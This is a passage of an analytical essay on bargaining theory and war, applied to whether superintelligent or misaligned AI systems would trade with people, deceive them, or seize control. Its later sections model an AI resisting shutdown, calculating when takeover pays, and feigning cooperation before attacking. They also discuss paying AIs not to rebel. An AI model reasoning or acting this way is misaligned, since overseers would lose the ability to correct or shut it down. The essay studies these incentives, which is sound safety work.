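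A large advantage to striking first can remove this safety. Suppose A would win 75% of the time if it attacked first and 45% of the time if B did. With no hatred, A needs a share of at least 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 to refrain from attacking, and B refrains only if A's share is at most 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65. Any larger advantage, or any h above zero, leaves no share that keeps both at peace. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large. European leaders in July 1914 apparently had extreme views about the value of striking first, but he does not find even them reasoning that one side would attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks such advantages more often make war more likely by narrowing the range of shares both sides would accept.

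Deterrence also leaves A's wish unchanged, so A will keep looking for a way to attack without retaliation. Deterrence weakens if A comes to think it will die anyway, because A then has little left to lose.

### Pure spite and unforgivingness

Clifton gives pure spite and unforgivingness as examples of preferences under which an agent loses nothing, by its own standards, from conflict. An unforgiving agent that doesn't get the settlement it prefers would rather punish the other agent forever than accept any other settlement.

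An unforgiving A is easier for B to live with than one that wants B dead, because B can have peace by giving A what it demands. The danger arises when two unforgiving agents demand incompatible things. If each insists on 70% of the territory, both act as though they had bound themselves to that demand, although neither chose to. *Reasons for Peace*, by Ramos-Mercado, describes a model in which motives such as vengeance or ethnic tension can make a combatant's demands inflexible. In that model, the weaker side concedes at the outset to avoid the conflict, but conceding would not protect B from an agent that wanted to eliminate it.

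Clifton thinks complete unforgivingness is as unlikely as pure spite, though he doesn't estimate how common either is. It does seem unlikely that an agent's only goal would be another's ruin, but much less extreme preferences can also eliminate the bargaining range. The A that wanted 0.9 of the territory cared more about land than about B's death, and it still had no deal to make with B.

Milder ill will also makes it harder to settle when the two sides disagree about who would win. In the first example, the total cost of the war was 0.3. The two sides can settle only if that cost is larger than h plus the amount by which they disagree about A's chance of winning. With no hatred, a settlement is still possible if A thinks its chance is 70% and B thinks it is 60%. With an h of 0.2, the same disagreement rules out a settlement, because h and the disagreement of 0.1 add up to the full cost of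 the war. Clifton adds that a liking for risk has a similar effect, since it makes an agent more willing to risk the losses of a war.

Disagreement about who would win can be very large on its own. Fearon reports that before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. If "almost certain" means 90%, the two sides' estimates of Russia's chances differed by 0.4. According to Fearon, most historians who have studied the case think the Japanese government did not want war for its own sake and would have compromised if Russia had.

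### Germany in 1939 and 1941

Many wars continue long after each side has learned how strong the other is, which is hard to explain if hidden information is the main cause of war. Powell reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and he cites Fearon's observation that after a few years, both sides of an insurgency usually understand each other well. Hatred could keep such wars going, but so could the inability to make binding promises, which is Powell's explanation, and the length of a war does not show which is responsible.

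Before the Second World War, the British government decided that it could not satisfy Germany's. Powell describes how Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler during the 1930s, hoping to learn what would content him. After Germany annexed Austria, a senior official at the British Foreign Office thought this might be the first step in an expansion eastwards, but that it need not be. When Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British became more confident that they were facing someone whose demands they would not meet.

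A few days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the Prime Minister about Hitler's wish to annex land in the East: "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Powell quotes the letter from Parker's history of the period.

In the simplest bargaining models, a state that knows exactly what its enemy wants always prefers to make concessions, because they avoid the losses of war. Powell argues that Britain does not fit this pattern, since it became less willing to make concessions as it learned more. He accepts that Hitler may have doubted that Britain would fight for Poland after giving way over Czechoslovakia. But he finds it hard to attribute Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940 to such doubt, because by then Britain had shown that it would fight.

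This is good evidence that Britain saw no acceptable settlement, but it does not show that Hitler's hatred was the reason. Halifax was writing about land. The British may have thought that Hitler would use each gain to demand more, as the Finns thought Stalin would. Hitler may also have liked risk, and Fearon names him as a possible exception to the rule that leaders dislike gambling with their states' survival. Hitler also had not declared an aim of annihilating Britain.

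In March 1941, Hitler told his generals that the coming war against the Soviet Union would be a war of annihilation. At the time, the Soviet Union was supplying Germany with grain and oil under a trade agreement. The deliveries continued until June, when Germany invaded despite badly needing them.

Even here, hatred is hard to separate from greed. Hitler wanted to take Soviet land as well as destroy the Soviet state, and the Germans expected a quick victory. An attacker that is nearly certain of winning easily will refuse almost any payment, whether it hates its victim or only wants what the victim has. The deliveries were a large payment, and they did not prevent the invasion. To show that no payment could have prevented it, historians would need evidence of what Hitler would have done if Stalin had offered him the land itself.

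## Agents that treat others as resources

An attacker that only wants its victim's land can do as much damage as one that hates the victim. The standard example of an agent indifferent to others is the paperclip maximizer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized and Eliezer Yudkowsky has often used in arguments about cooperation.

If two outcomes contain the same number of paperclips, a paperclip maximizer doesn't care which it gets, even if everyone is alive in one and dead in the other. It wouldn't give up even one paperclip to have B dead. An agent that aims to eliminate B would choose the outcome in which B is dead, and would give up some paperclips to get it.

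A paperclip maximizer still has to take B into account, because B can affect the number of paperclips. B may be a source of material, since its land contains iron. It may be an obstacle, if it could switch the maximizer off. It may also be a supplier, if it makes wire more cheaply than the maximizer can. B is often all three, and the maximizer treats it in whichever way yields the most paperclips.

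### A prisoner's dilemma with a paperclip maximizer

In the usual prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each decide whether to testify against the other. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), Yudkowsky objects that most readers feel some sympathy for the other prisoner, so their real preferences don't match the prison sentences in the story. He therefore replaces the prisoners with humanity and a paperclip maximizer from another dimension.

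Four billion people have a fatal disease that only one substance can cure. Humanity can produce the substance only by working with the maximizer, which can turn it into paperclips. Each side then has one chance to grab more than its share, but grabbing destroys some of the substance.

| | Maximizer holds back | Maximizer grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
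| Humans grab | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Both sides do better if neither grabs than if both do. People and an agent with no concern for human life can therefore both gain from a deal. But whatever the other side does, each does better by grabbing, so they need something to hold them to the deal. Yudkowsky rules out the usual remedies. The two sides have never met before and will never meet again, and the maximizer doesn't care about paperclips in our universe, so people can't use those to reward or punish it.

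A maximizer that hated people enough would gain nothing from the deal. Suppose it would give up h paperclips to stop a billion people from being cured. The result is then worth 2 − 2h paperclips to it if both sides hold back and 1 − h if both grab, so it prefers the deal only if h is less than 1. If h is greater than 1, it would refuse even a contract that a court could enforce, whereas the indifferent maximizer would sign.

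### Trade against seizure

Suppose that A is a paperclip maximizer and B makes wire. B gives A enough wire each year for 5 paperclips, and A expects this to continue for 30 years. A could instead conquer B, losing 30 paperclips in the process, and melt down everything B has to make 100. Or it might be able to rebuild B's matter into machines that make 8 paperclips a year.

| What A does | Paperclips over 30 years |
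|---|---|
| Trades with B | 5 × 30 = 150 |
| Conquers B and melts everything down | 100 − 30 = 70 |
| Conquers B and builds machines | 8 × 30 − 30 = 210 |

A trades if it can only melt things down but attacks if it can build the machines, even though B is an equally useful supplier in both cases. The machines need to yield only slightly more than 6 paperclips a year to make the attack worthwhile.

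B can respond by paying more or by making itself harder to conquer. If the machines yield 8 a year, B would have to pay more than 7 a year or raise the cost of conquest above 90. Hatred adds to what A gains from conquest, as in the model of war over territory. If A could only melt B down, it would attack only if it valued B's destruction at more than 80 paperclips.

Patience can protect B or endanger it, depending on what A can do with B's matter. If A can only melt B down, it trades when it expects the trade to last more than 14 years, since 5 × 14 = 70. If A can build the machines, it trades only when it is planning for less than 10 years, because over longer periods the extra 3 paperclips a year outweigh what A loses in the conquest.

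A may also trade now and attack later. If A won't know how to build the machines until year ten, it can gain 50 paperclips from trade and then 8 × 20 − 30 = 130 from conquest, for a total of 180. B would see ten years of honest dealing, even though A had planned the attack from the beginning.

### What comparative advantage leaves out

David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage seems to offer the weaker party more protection than this. It states that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the law in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) with two countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

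| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is better at both jobs, but its advantage is larger in buns. It makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, which saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

The arithmetic of comparative advantage is right, and the economics writer Noah Smith has applied it to AI, arguing that people could keep plentiful, well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at every task. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* replies to Smith that the model relies on simplifying assumptions that break down far from the setting it was developed for. Two of these assumptions matter here.

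Yudkowsky remarks that the law of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour, including Sylvania's, goes on existing. Suppose that Freedonia could fill Sylvania with its own machines, and that an hour of machine work needs the same space and energy as an hour of Sylvanian work. In the 45 hours that Sylvania now works, the machines would make about 52 hotdogs with buns for Freedonia. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, enough to make about one hotdog with a bun. Trading with Sylvania is therefore better for Freedonia than leaving the land empty, but worse than filling it with machines.

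Another assumption is that each party can refuse to trade and be left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024), a response to Yudkowsky, points out that Ricardo's countries own themselves and can support themselves if they don't trade. The post imagines an evil version of Ricardo's England whose dictator conquers Portugal and makes everyone there produce wine. The dictator would still assign each country the work it was relatively best at, as a slave owner could do with slaves, but Portugal might be worse off than on its own.

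A could also force B to work. Suppose B makes wire for 9 paperclips a year and needs 2.5 of that to live. If A enslaved B, it could take the other 6.5 a year, or 6.5 × 30 − 30 = 165 over the whole period, which is more than the 150 it gets from trade. But B can stay free by giving A more than 5.5 a year, and it can spare up to 6.5. A doesn't care whether B is free, so it accepts, and having to guard slaves would make it more willing to accept. If A can build the machines, B would have to give more than 7 a year, which is more than it can spare.

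Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the weaker party can live on what it earns. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about artificial general intelligence, notes that the principle determines who should do which task to maximize output, not what anyone gets paid. If additional AI workers are cheap enough, human wages could fall below subsistence. The post compares people with horses, whose numbers have fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890 and by 90% in Europe.

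*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that AI will not replace workers the way engines replaced horses. Engines could do everything that employers wanted from a horse, but AI systems are not perfect substitutes for people. People can also use new technology to become more productive, and they own the AI systems and will spend part of the profits on things that other people make. These are good reasons to expect wages to hold up for a time in an economy that people control. They are weaker when the AI system is itself a party to the deal, because an agent that can take what it wants doesn't have to respect anyone's ownership of it.

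### Sparing Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky mainly argues against the hope that superintelligent AI systems, far more capable than people, would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. If such a system built a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, it would lose only 0.000000045% of the energy by leaving a hole that let sunlight through to Earth. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send the money without a reason.

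People could trade for the sunlight only if they used it to make something the system valued more than whatever the system could make with the same sunlight, which Yudkowsky thinks would be odd. He compares the trade to selling Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if Arnault would enjoy the cookie that much, he won't pay $77 if he can buy it for less elsewhere.

The argument is sound for a strictly indifferent agent, since such an agent won't give anything up without getting something in return. Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay replied that real systems might not be strictly indifferent. One pointed out that Arnault has given large sums to charity, and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems might care about people a little. Another answered that caring a little may not be enough. An AI system that would pay only a dollar to keep someone alive would let that person die if air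 and food cost more than a dollar after it had taken the Earth apart.

How much an agent must care about people to keep them alive depends on how much energy that takes. An agent willing to give up a billionth of its energy would leave the hole, which takes less than half a billionth. An agent willing to give up only a ten-billionth would not, but it might find a way that uses less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of what the hole would let through. People kept alive on so little might not like their lives, and one reader worried more about an AI system that cared about people in a distorted way than about one that didn't care at all.

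How much the system gives up by sparing people also depends on when it has to decide. Earth is a tiny part of what it could eventually control, but at first it can reach little else. If it needs Earth's metal and energy to build its first collectors, sparing people may delay all its later growth.

Another reader suggested that an AI system might spare people to protect its reputation. If it ever met other powerful systems, they might be reluctant to trade with one that had destroyed its makers. This gives even an agent indifferent to people a reason to spare them. But the other systems might regard humans as incapable of making agreements, in which case killing them would not be evidence of how the system treated its trading partners.

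### Why people don't trade with ants

Sceptics about trade with powerful AI systems often say that people don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, agrees that people don't, but disputes the usual explanation that ants have nothing people both want and can't simply take.

Grace lists many jobs that ants could do, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, mending small cracks, driving other insects off crops and detecting smoke inside walls. People can kill the ants and take their dirt, but they can't get most of these services by force.

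The ants' wages would be low. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day. That much sugar would cost around $3, and Grace guesses that $5 would attract them. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small carcass, and she estimates that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than that. The ants could therefore clean the floor for about $5 a day, whereas a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

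Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay them, and because an ant may not remember a commitment for five minutes. Otherwise, people could offer a colony a plate of honey to leave the kitchen. AI systems can communicate with people, so even people with little else to offer could agree to move out of the way.

Being far stronger than a supplier is therefore not in itself a reason to kill it. Even if A could conquer B without using any resources, melting B down would yield only 100 paperclips, compared with 150 from trade. The machines, not A's strength, make B worth more dead than alive. Greater strength may let A force B to work for less, but A still needs B alive.

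Grace concedes that ants can do many things people can't, and that at some point people will have no such advantage over AI systems. She thinks people might remain useful in small niches for a while. A niche protects people only if AI systems can't make better use of what those people consume, and even people who love ants pour concrete over ant nests to build a car park.

### Would an AI system settle or fight?

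Matthew Barnett, of the AI company Mechanize, argues that an AI system with goals unlike ours would probably prefer a negotiated settlement to a war. War harms both sides, and he sees no good reason to expect any of the usual obstacles to a settlement between rational parties: uncertainty about the opponent's strength, unenforceable promises, and indivisible prizes.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), uses Fearon's model of bargaining and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that uncertainty about strength is especially likely, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the war would be unlike any before it, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. He also argues that promises would be unreliable, because an AI system's power could grow quickly and in sudden jumps, so terms it accepts this year might not satisfy it next year.

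Goldstein also expects the two sides to struggle to keep a war limited. Human enemies can sometimes agree to spare cities or civilians, because each side has them and expects the other to recognize the same limit. An AI system may have no cities, civilians or territory for people to spare in return.

Based on this diagnosis, he suggests measuring AI capabilities more carefully, limiting how fast they grow, making AI systems more like people, perhaps even by giving them territory, and letting them take part in democratic politics. These measures would help with an AI system that was indifferent to people and could gain from peace, but they wouldn't lead to a settlement with one that wanted people dead whatever it had to give up.

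Goldstein restricts the argument to AI systems with roughly human levels of power. He writes that models of strategic conflict don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the losses from conflict shrink as one side becomes overwhelmingly stronger. An imbalance that large removes the gains from avoiding conflict that Barnett relies on.

Even when a settlement exists, it may be a poor one. In the example with the machines, suppose B surrenders everything and lives on a pension from A. A will give B at most 30 paperclips over the 30 years, or one a year, because that is all A would lose in a war. B needs 2.5 a year to live. If B is a population, at most two-fifths of it could survive.

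Barnett has suggested that people could be well off with a very small share of the total. That may be true once an AI system controls many solar systems, but people would first have to survive the years before that. Eight billion people living as densely as people do in Bangladesh would cover about 4% of the world's land, not counting farms or mines elsewhere. To keep this land, people would have to be able to do enough damage in a war that the AI system would be better off leaving it to them. The more valuable the land is to the system, the more damage that would take.

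### Shutdown without legal rights

AI systems also have a reason to fight if people might switch them off. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law strengthens this reason because it currently treats an AI system as the property of the company that made it. If a system shared 40% of the company's goals, the company would do better to replace it with one that shared 80%. The system would then have a reason to resist, since it can't pursue its goals after being switched off or reprogrammed. Its resistance would give people more reason to shut it down.

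In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and an AI system each do best by trying to disable or destroy the other, whatever the other does. Yet both would prefer mutual peace to mutual conflict, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The AI system has reason to attack people because they are an obstacle to its goals, even if it doesn't hate them.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how strong this incentive could be. An AI system earns a reward r in each period until people switch it off, which they do with probability p per period. It values a reward in the next period at γ times the same reward now. If it cooperates for good, its expected total is

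r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

If it seizes control, it pays a cost C and earns nothing else in the first period. After that it earns r in every period, for a total of

γr / (1 − γ) − C.

Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1% per period. With γ = 0.99, cooperation is worth about 50r and seizing control is worth 99r − C, so the system attacks if C, its loss from attacking, is less than about 49 periods' reward. With γ = 0.9, cooperation is worth about 9.2r and seizing control is worth only 9r − C, so the system wouldn't attack even if C were zero. As in the machines example, looking further ahead makes seizing control more attractive.

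Saklakov assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds. If failure meant immediate shutdown, the far-sighted system would gain from trying only if its chance of success were above 51%, even if the attempt had no other downside. If people could commit to never switching the system off, cooperation would be worth 100r and the system would have no reason to attack.

### Contracts and property

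Salib and Goldstein don't think giving an AI system a right not to be switched off would solve the problem, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AI systems became more capable. They also describe such rights as roughly zero-sum, because these rights benefit the AI system only by making people correspondingly worse off. Threatening to punish the system wouldn't help either, since it already expects to be switched off and has little left to lose.

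One proposal would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them, as corporations can. An AI system might then supply a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power to use for its own goals. Each side would receive something it valued more than what it gave up.

A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because a party that had been destroyed could not sue. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on many small contracts, each of which a court could enforce. No single contract requires either side to trust the other with its survival, but a war would end all of them. If the expected gains from continued trade are large enough, both sides do better by staying at peace.

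Salib and Goldstein think property would also make punishment effective, because a court can fine an AI system that has money or stop it from doing business. They therefore regard these basic rights as a condition for imposing duties on AI systems. They don't think AI systems would need political rights for the scheme to work.

In the trade-or-seizure example, these rights raise what A gets from trade, possibly by a lot, but they don't lower what A would get from the machines. Once A can replace B at a profit, the gains from trade no longer deter A from seizure. Enforcement has to do so instead, and courts can restrain A only as long as somebody can overpower it.

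Salib and Goldstein accept that private rights are not a complete solution. Like Goldstein's account of war, their argument applies to AI systems of moderate power. People can reliably control weaker systems without bargaining with them, and much stronger systems may need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. Salib and Goldstein think the middle range is wide, because comparative advantage could keep people useful long after AI systems surpass them. This assumes that people stay in place, and that assumption is the weak point of Ricardo's argument when one side can replace the other.

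They also discuss the risk that an AI system would use its earnings to become powerful enough to attack. They consider this less likely than it seems, because the rights that let the system grow also give it more to lose. But if the system's chance of winning grows faster than its gains from trade, B is like the state in Fearon's model that gives away territory and then faces larger demands.

### Paying an AI system not to rebel

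An AI developer could offer an AI system payment without waiting for new laws, but it would be difficult to offer enough. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, describes a paperclip maximizer with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values each additional unit of resources equally, it will refuse anything less than half the universe. People wouldn't want to give up that much, and the AI system would have little reason to believe they would.

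The paper therefore proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse, so that each additional dollar is worth less to them than the one before. In its main example, an AI system values w dollars at

1 − e^(−0.01w).

This number approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the whole universe is worth only slightly more to the system than a few hundred dollars. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, while the system thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay as promised. The rebellion is worth 0.5. A promise of $394 is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), or slightly more than 0.5, so the system cooperates. Spread over time, with future payments discounted at 10% a year, the $394 comes to about ten cents a day.

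A much less risk-averse system would still be affordable. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the system would want $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could be far less than its work was worth. But a system that was too risk-averse might steal ten dollars that it was almost sure to get away with rather than wait for a larger payment it was less sure of.

No payment works if the AI system thinks its chance of winning is higher than its chance of being paid. If it puts its chance of success at 99% and the chance of payment at 95%, even an infinite sum would be worth only 0.95 to it. The proposal is therefore meant for AI systems that are not yet sure of victory. Developers could pay these systems to admit that their goals differ from the intended ones, or to help make later systems safe. Training has not yet been shown to reliably produce such an attitude to risk,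 though the paper argues that a rough approximation would be enough.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* discusses AI systems that want things developers can easily provide, such as a high score from a grader. The post compares this with hunger. Almost anyone would steal food if they had no other way to get it, but people who get hungry can still be good when food is available. Developers could give such a system a high score every time, unless they caught it undermining their control.

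To find the right reward, developers would let the system choose between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99% chance of whatever it most wanted among the things they could easily provide. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the system was indifferent between the two. If the system wanted only such things and was 95% confident that the developers would keep providing the reward, it would try to take over only if it thought it had more than about a 94% chance of success (99% of 95%).

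The approach depends on finding out what the system wants, which is the main difficulty according to the post. When its author tried the procedure twice on the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one trial, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with another $5 for completing the task.

Redwood Research also warns that satisfying an AI system's easily met wants could free it to pursue worse ones, just as people who no longer have to search for food have more time to organize a rebellion. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would keep a system so easily satisfied. If one escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, its makers would call it a failure and build another. He expects the pressure to solve harder problems to select for AI systems that pursue their goals more relentlessly.

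These schemes suit indifferent agents because they care only about what they receive. A paperclip maximizer doesn't mind that its cooperation makes people healthier or richer, so people can keep almost all the gains if its own demands are small. If it is partly spiteful, it sees their gains as a loss and demands more in return for cooperating.

No deal of this kind works with a purely spiteful AI system. Such a system cares only about people's losses, so it values money only if giving it up hurts them or the system can spend it on hurting them. Redwood Research accordingly lists motives to cause direct harm among those that are hard to satisfy. If the system disliked risk, it might accept a small but certain harm to people instead of a gamble on a large one, like the enemies who both preferred a truce. But people would then have to accept harm as their side of the deal. If the system also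 counted their relief as its own loss, it would like the deal less the more they valued escaping the larger harm.

### Telling indifference from hatred

An indifferent attacker and a hateful one may both refuse a payment, so refusal alone is weak evidence of which it is. Changing how much the attacker would lose by attacking is more informative. In the original raid, the A that wanted only grain gave up once a raid would mean losing 5 sacks, while the A with a spite weight of one half continued until the loss reached 10. An attacker that continues after the material gains have plainly disappeared probably wants something else, though it may just have misjudged its chances.

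Changing who supplies the sacks is a better test. An indifferent A will accept four sacks from a neighbour as readily as from B. A spiteful A gets more satisfaction if they come from B, because B then has less, and an A that wants B gone may prefer a deal that brings fewer sacks but leaves B weaker.

A's conduct after victory is further evidence of whether it hates B or is merely indifferent. An indifferent A stops spending effort on B once it has the land and B can no longer threaten it. It might let the survivors leave, or employ them if they are useful. If A keeps killing prisoners who would be worth more to it alive, hatred is a more likely motive. But A may fear them, as Genghis Khan feared the peoples he defeated early in his career, so the killing is the strongest evidence of hatred when the prisoners clearly can't fight back or return.

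The clearest sign of whether A wants people dead or only wants their resources is how it treats people who own nothing useful. Suppose a few survivors live on a barren island and pose no danger to A. Reaching them would use up resources that could make 100 paperclips, and everything on the island could make only 10. A would leave them alone if it only wanted paperclips, but it would go and kill them if it valued their deaths at more than 90 paperclips.

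If the trip used up only 5 paperclips, the maximizer would send a ship too. An agent that needs few resources to turn any matter into paperclips would have a use for almost anyone's possessions or body, so its behaviour towards the survivors would look the same whether or not it hated them.

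## Deals in which the victim has no part

If A wants B dead, A and B may have no deal to make, but A can still trade with everyone else. If someone is willing to help bring about B's death, A can trade for that help too.

### Selling to both sides

Suppose A and B are at war and care only about winning, so their preferences are exactly opposed. C makes cannons and wants wool, which A and B both have and neither needs. C doesn't care who wins. The table gives A's chance of victory.

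| | B buys no cannon | B buys a cannon |
|---|---|---|
| A buys no cannon | 50% | 30% |
| A buys a cannon | 70% | 50% |

Buying a cannon raises A's chance of victory by 20 percentage points whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both buy from C. Each side's chance ends up at 50%, where it started, and only C is better off. C couldn't raise both sides' chances even if it gave its cannons away, because they always add up to 100%.

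If A and B had a use for the wool, their preferences would no longer be exactly opposed. Suppose each values its wool as much as five percentage points. Each still does better by buying a cannon, but if both buy, each ends up with the equivalent of 45% instead of 50%. Both would gain by agreeing not to buy, which would leave C without customers.

### When B has two enemies

Now suppose C also has a grudge against B. A wants B's barn burned, and C wants B's orchard destroyed. Each would work up to three days for this. But A lives next to the orchard and C lives next to the barn, so each would need four days to do the damage they want, and neither does it.

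If B's two enemies swap jobs, each spends one day on the job next door to him and gets a result he values at three days' work. B loses both the barn and the orchard, though neither enemy would have acted without the trade.

B can still try to outbid them. The swap is worth two days' work to each of them, so B has to offer A more than two days' work to refuse it. C could then offer A up to two more days to go ahead, so B may have to offer more than four. But B needs to persuade only one of them, because neither will do its part without the other.

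### Cooperation without contact

A and C would normally have to talk to arrange the swap. But some decision theorists think agents can cooperate without any contact. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) finds that two agents who cooperate this way can also leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts a game from the writer Douglas Hofstadter that helps illustrate the idea. Twenty people receive the same letter and have to reply without consulting each other. Each can either cooperate, which adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. All care only about their own money.

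Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Yet whatever the others do, each player gets $5 more by defecting. Hofstadter also tells the players in the letter that he chose them because they reason alike. A player who decides to cooperate should therefore expect most of the others to do the same, just as people who do the same sum expect to get the same answer. Cooperating doesn't cause the others to cooperate, but it is evidence that they will. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

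Many philosophers reject this argument for cooperating. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice causes, and so should defect. Oesterheld disagrees, but he cites a survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers took the causal side in Newcomb's problem, the best-known test case, and about 20% took the other side.

Even people who accept superrational reasoning can rarely use it. If a postal worker who is almost always right tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect, the player's own choice is no longer useful evidence about the others, and defecting gives the player a better result. People usually know a lot about each other from other sources, so Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little on Earth. He applies it to civilizations too far apart ever to communicate, which probably exist if the universe is large enough.

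In a related idea, acausal trade, each side predicts what the other wants and provides it, expecting the other to do the same. In *Acausal trade*, a series of posts, Stuart Armstrong imagines agents in separate rooms who will never meet and can't be sure the others exist. Each can act only in its own room, where it can choose to serve the others' wishes at some loss to its own.

### Twenty sadists

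Oesterheld also describes a "donation game for sadists". The twenty players are now sadists who enjoy nothing except torturing people, and their reward is time with a victim instead of money. If the numbers stay the same, each gets 38 hours if all cooperate and 5 if all defect. Given their preferences, they should cooperate, although this raises total torture from 100 hours to 760.

Oesterheld accepts that the moral choice would be to defect, but argues that decision theory is about how to achieve one's aims, whatever they are. Agents can therefore reason alike about cooperation while wanting very different things, some of which may be terrible.

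The sadists can cooperate because their victims are not among the players. Suppose instead that the players want money, as before, but each also puts a negative weight s, for spite, on every other player's money. If everyone gets m dollars, each player values the outcome at m − 19sm. They all prefer more money for everyone only if s is below 1/19, or about 0.05. With a weight of 0.1, each player prefers universal defection, worth 5 − 9.5 = −4.5, to universal cooperation, worth 38 − 72.2 = −34.2.

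Twenty sadists can therefore cooperate where twenty mildly spiteful people can't. A spite weight of 0.1 would hardly affect a deal between two people, but here each player minds the winnings of nineteen others.

### What this kind of cooperation requires

Oesterheld gives five conditions for taking part in superrational cooperation across the universe:

1. The agent cares about the state of the world, not only about its own actions or feelings.
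2. It cares about what happens in places where other cooperators may live.
3. Others can work out what it wants.
4. Others have the power to help it get what it wants.
5. Cooperation produces gains from compromise, so that everyone is better off than if nobody had cooperated.

Some destructive agents do not meet the earlier conditions. If A wants to be the one who strikes B, nobody elsewhere can provide that. If A hates only its neighbours and cares about nothing farther away, distant agents can do nothing for it.

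For the last condition, Oesterheld imagines two universes. A queen who wants only paperclips rules one, and a king who wants only staples rules the other. They reason alike, and each has a hundred tons of steel. If the queen turns ten tons into staples for the king, and he turns ten tons into paperclips for her, each gets the same amount of what they want as they would have without the swap. They gain nothing from trading, even though neither hates the other.

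The king and queen are opposed over how to use the steel, but not over everything, since both would be worse off if half of everyone's steel rusted away. Their problem is that, given how each already uses their own steel, no change could help one without hurting the other.

Compromise can also make both monarchs worse off, which Oesterheld calls a "below-zero-sum" trade-off. Suppose production becomes more efficient as it grows, so that 100 tons of steel makes 100 crates of either product but 50 tons makes only 25. If both monarchs divide their steel equally between the two products, together they make 50 crates of paperclips for the queen and 50 crates of staples for the king, instead of 100 of each.

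Oesterheld expects zero-sum cases to be rare, because most resources are better suited to one aim than to another. If the queen's steel made twice as many staples as paperclips, and the king's made twice as many paperclips as staples, each could get twice as much of what they want by having the other make it. But this wouldn't help if the king wanted as few paperclips as possible, because every paperclip would be a loss to him, whichever steel it came from.

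### How alike the agents have to be

So far, the agents have reasoned so similarly that they always make the same choice. Now suppose A and B each choose between keeping something they value at 1 and giving the other agent something it values at b. Whatever one does, the other has an 80% chance of doing the same.

If A gives, it expects to receive 0.8b. If it keeps, it has 1 and still expects to receive 0.2b. Giving is therefore better only if 0.6b > 1, or b > 5/3. This is Oesterheld's threshold for imperfect correlation. If the chance of a match were 60%, b would have to be more than 5, and at 50% no benefit would be large enough.

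Spite raises the value of b needed to make giving the better choice. Suppose A and B also have the same spite weight, s. If A gives, B certainly gains b and has a 20% chance of also keeping its own 1, so A expects 0.8b − s(b + 0.2). If A keeps, it expects 1 + 0.2b − 0.8s. Giving is better when b(0.6 − s) is more than 1 − 0.6s.

| Spite weight of each | The benefit to the other must exceed |
|---|---|
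| 0 | 1.67 |
| 0.3 | 2.73 |
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.6 to 1 | No benefit is enough |

With an enforceable contract, A and B would exchange gifts at any weight below 1, as long as b was more than 1. Without one, they can't once the weight reaches 0.6, because A's gift is certain to enrich B, which A resents, while B's gift in return is only likely.

### Why reasoning alike doesn't help exact opposites

Correlation can replace a contract, but it can't create gains from trade. If A and B both have a spite weight of 1, their preferences are exactly opposed. Even if they are certain to make the same choice, giving is worth b − b = 0 to each and keeping is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so neither gains from an agreement to give.

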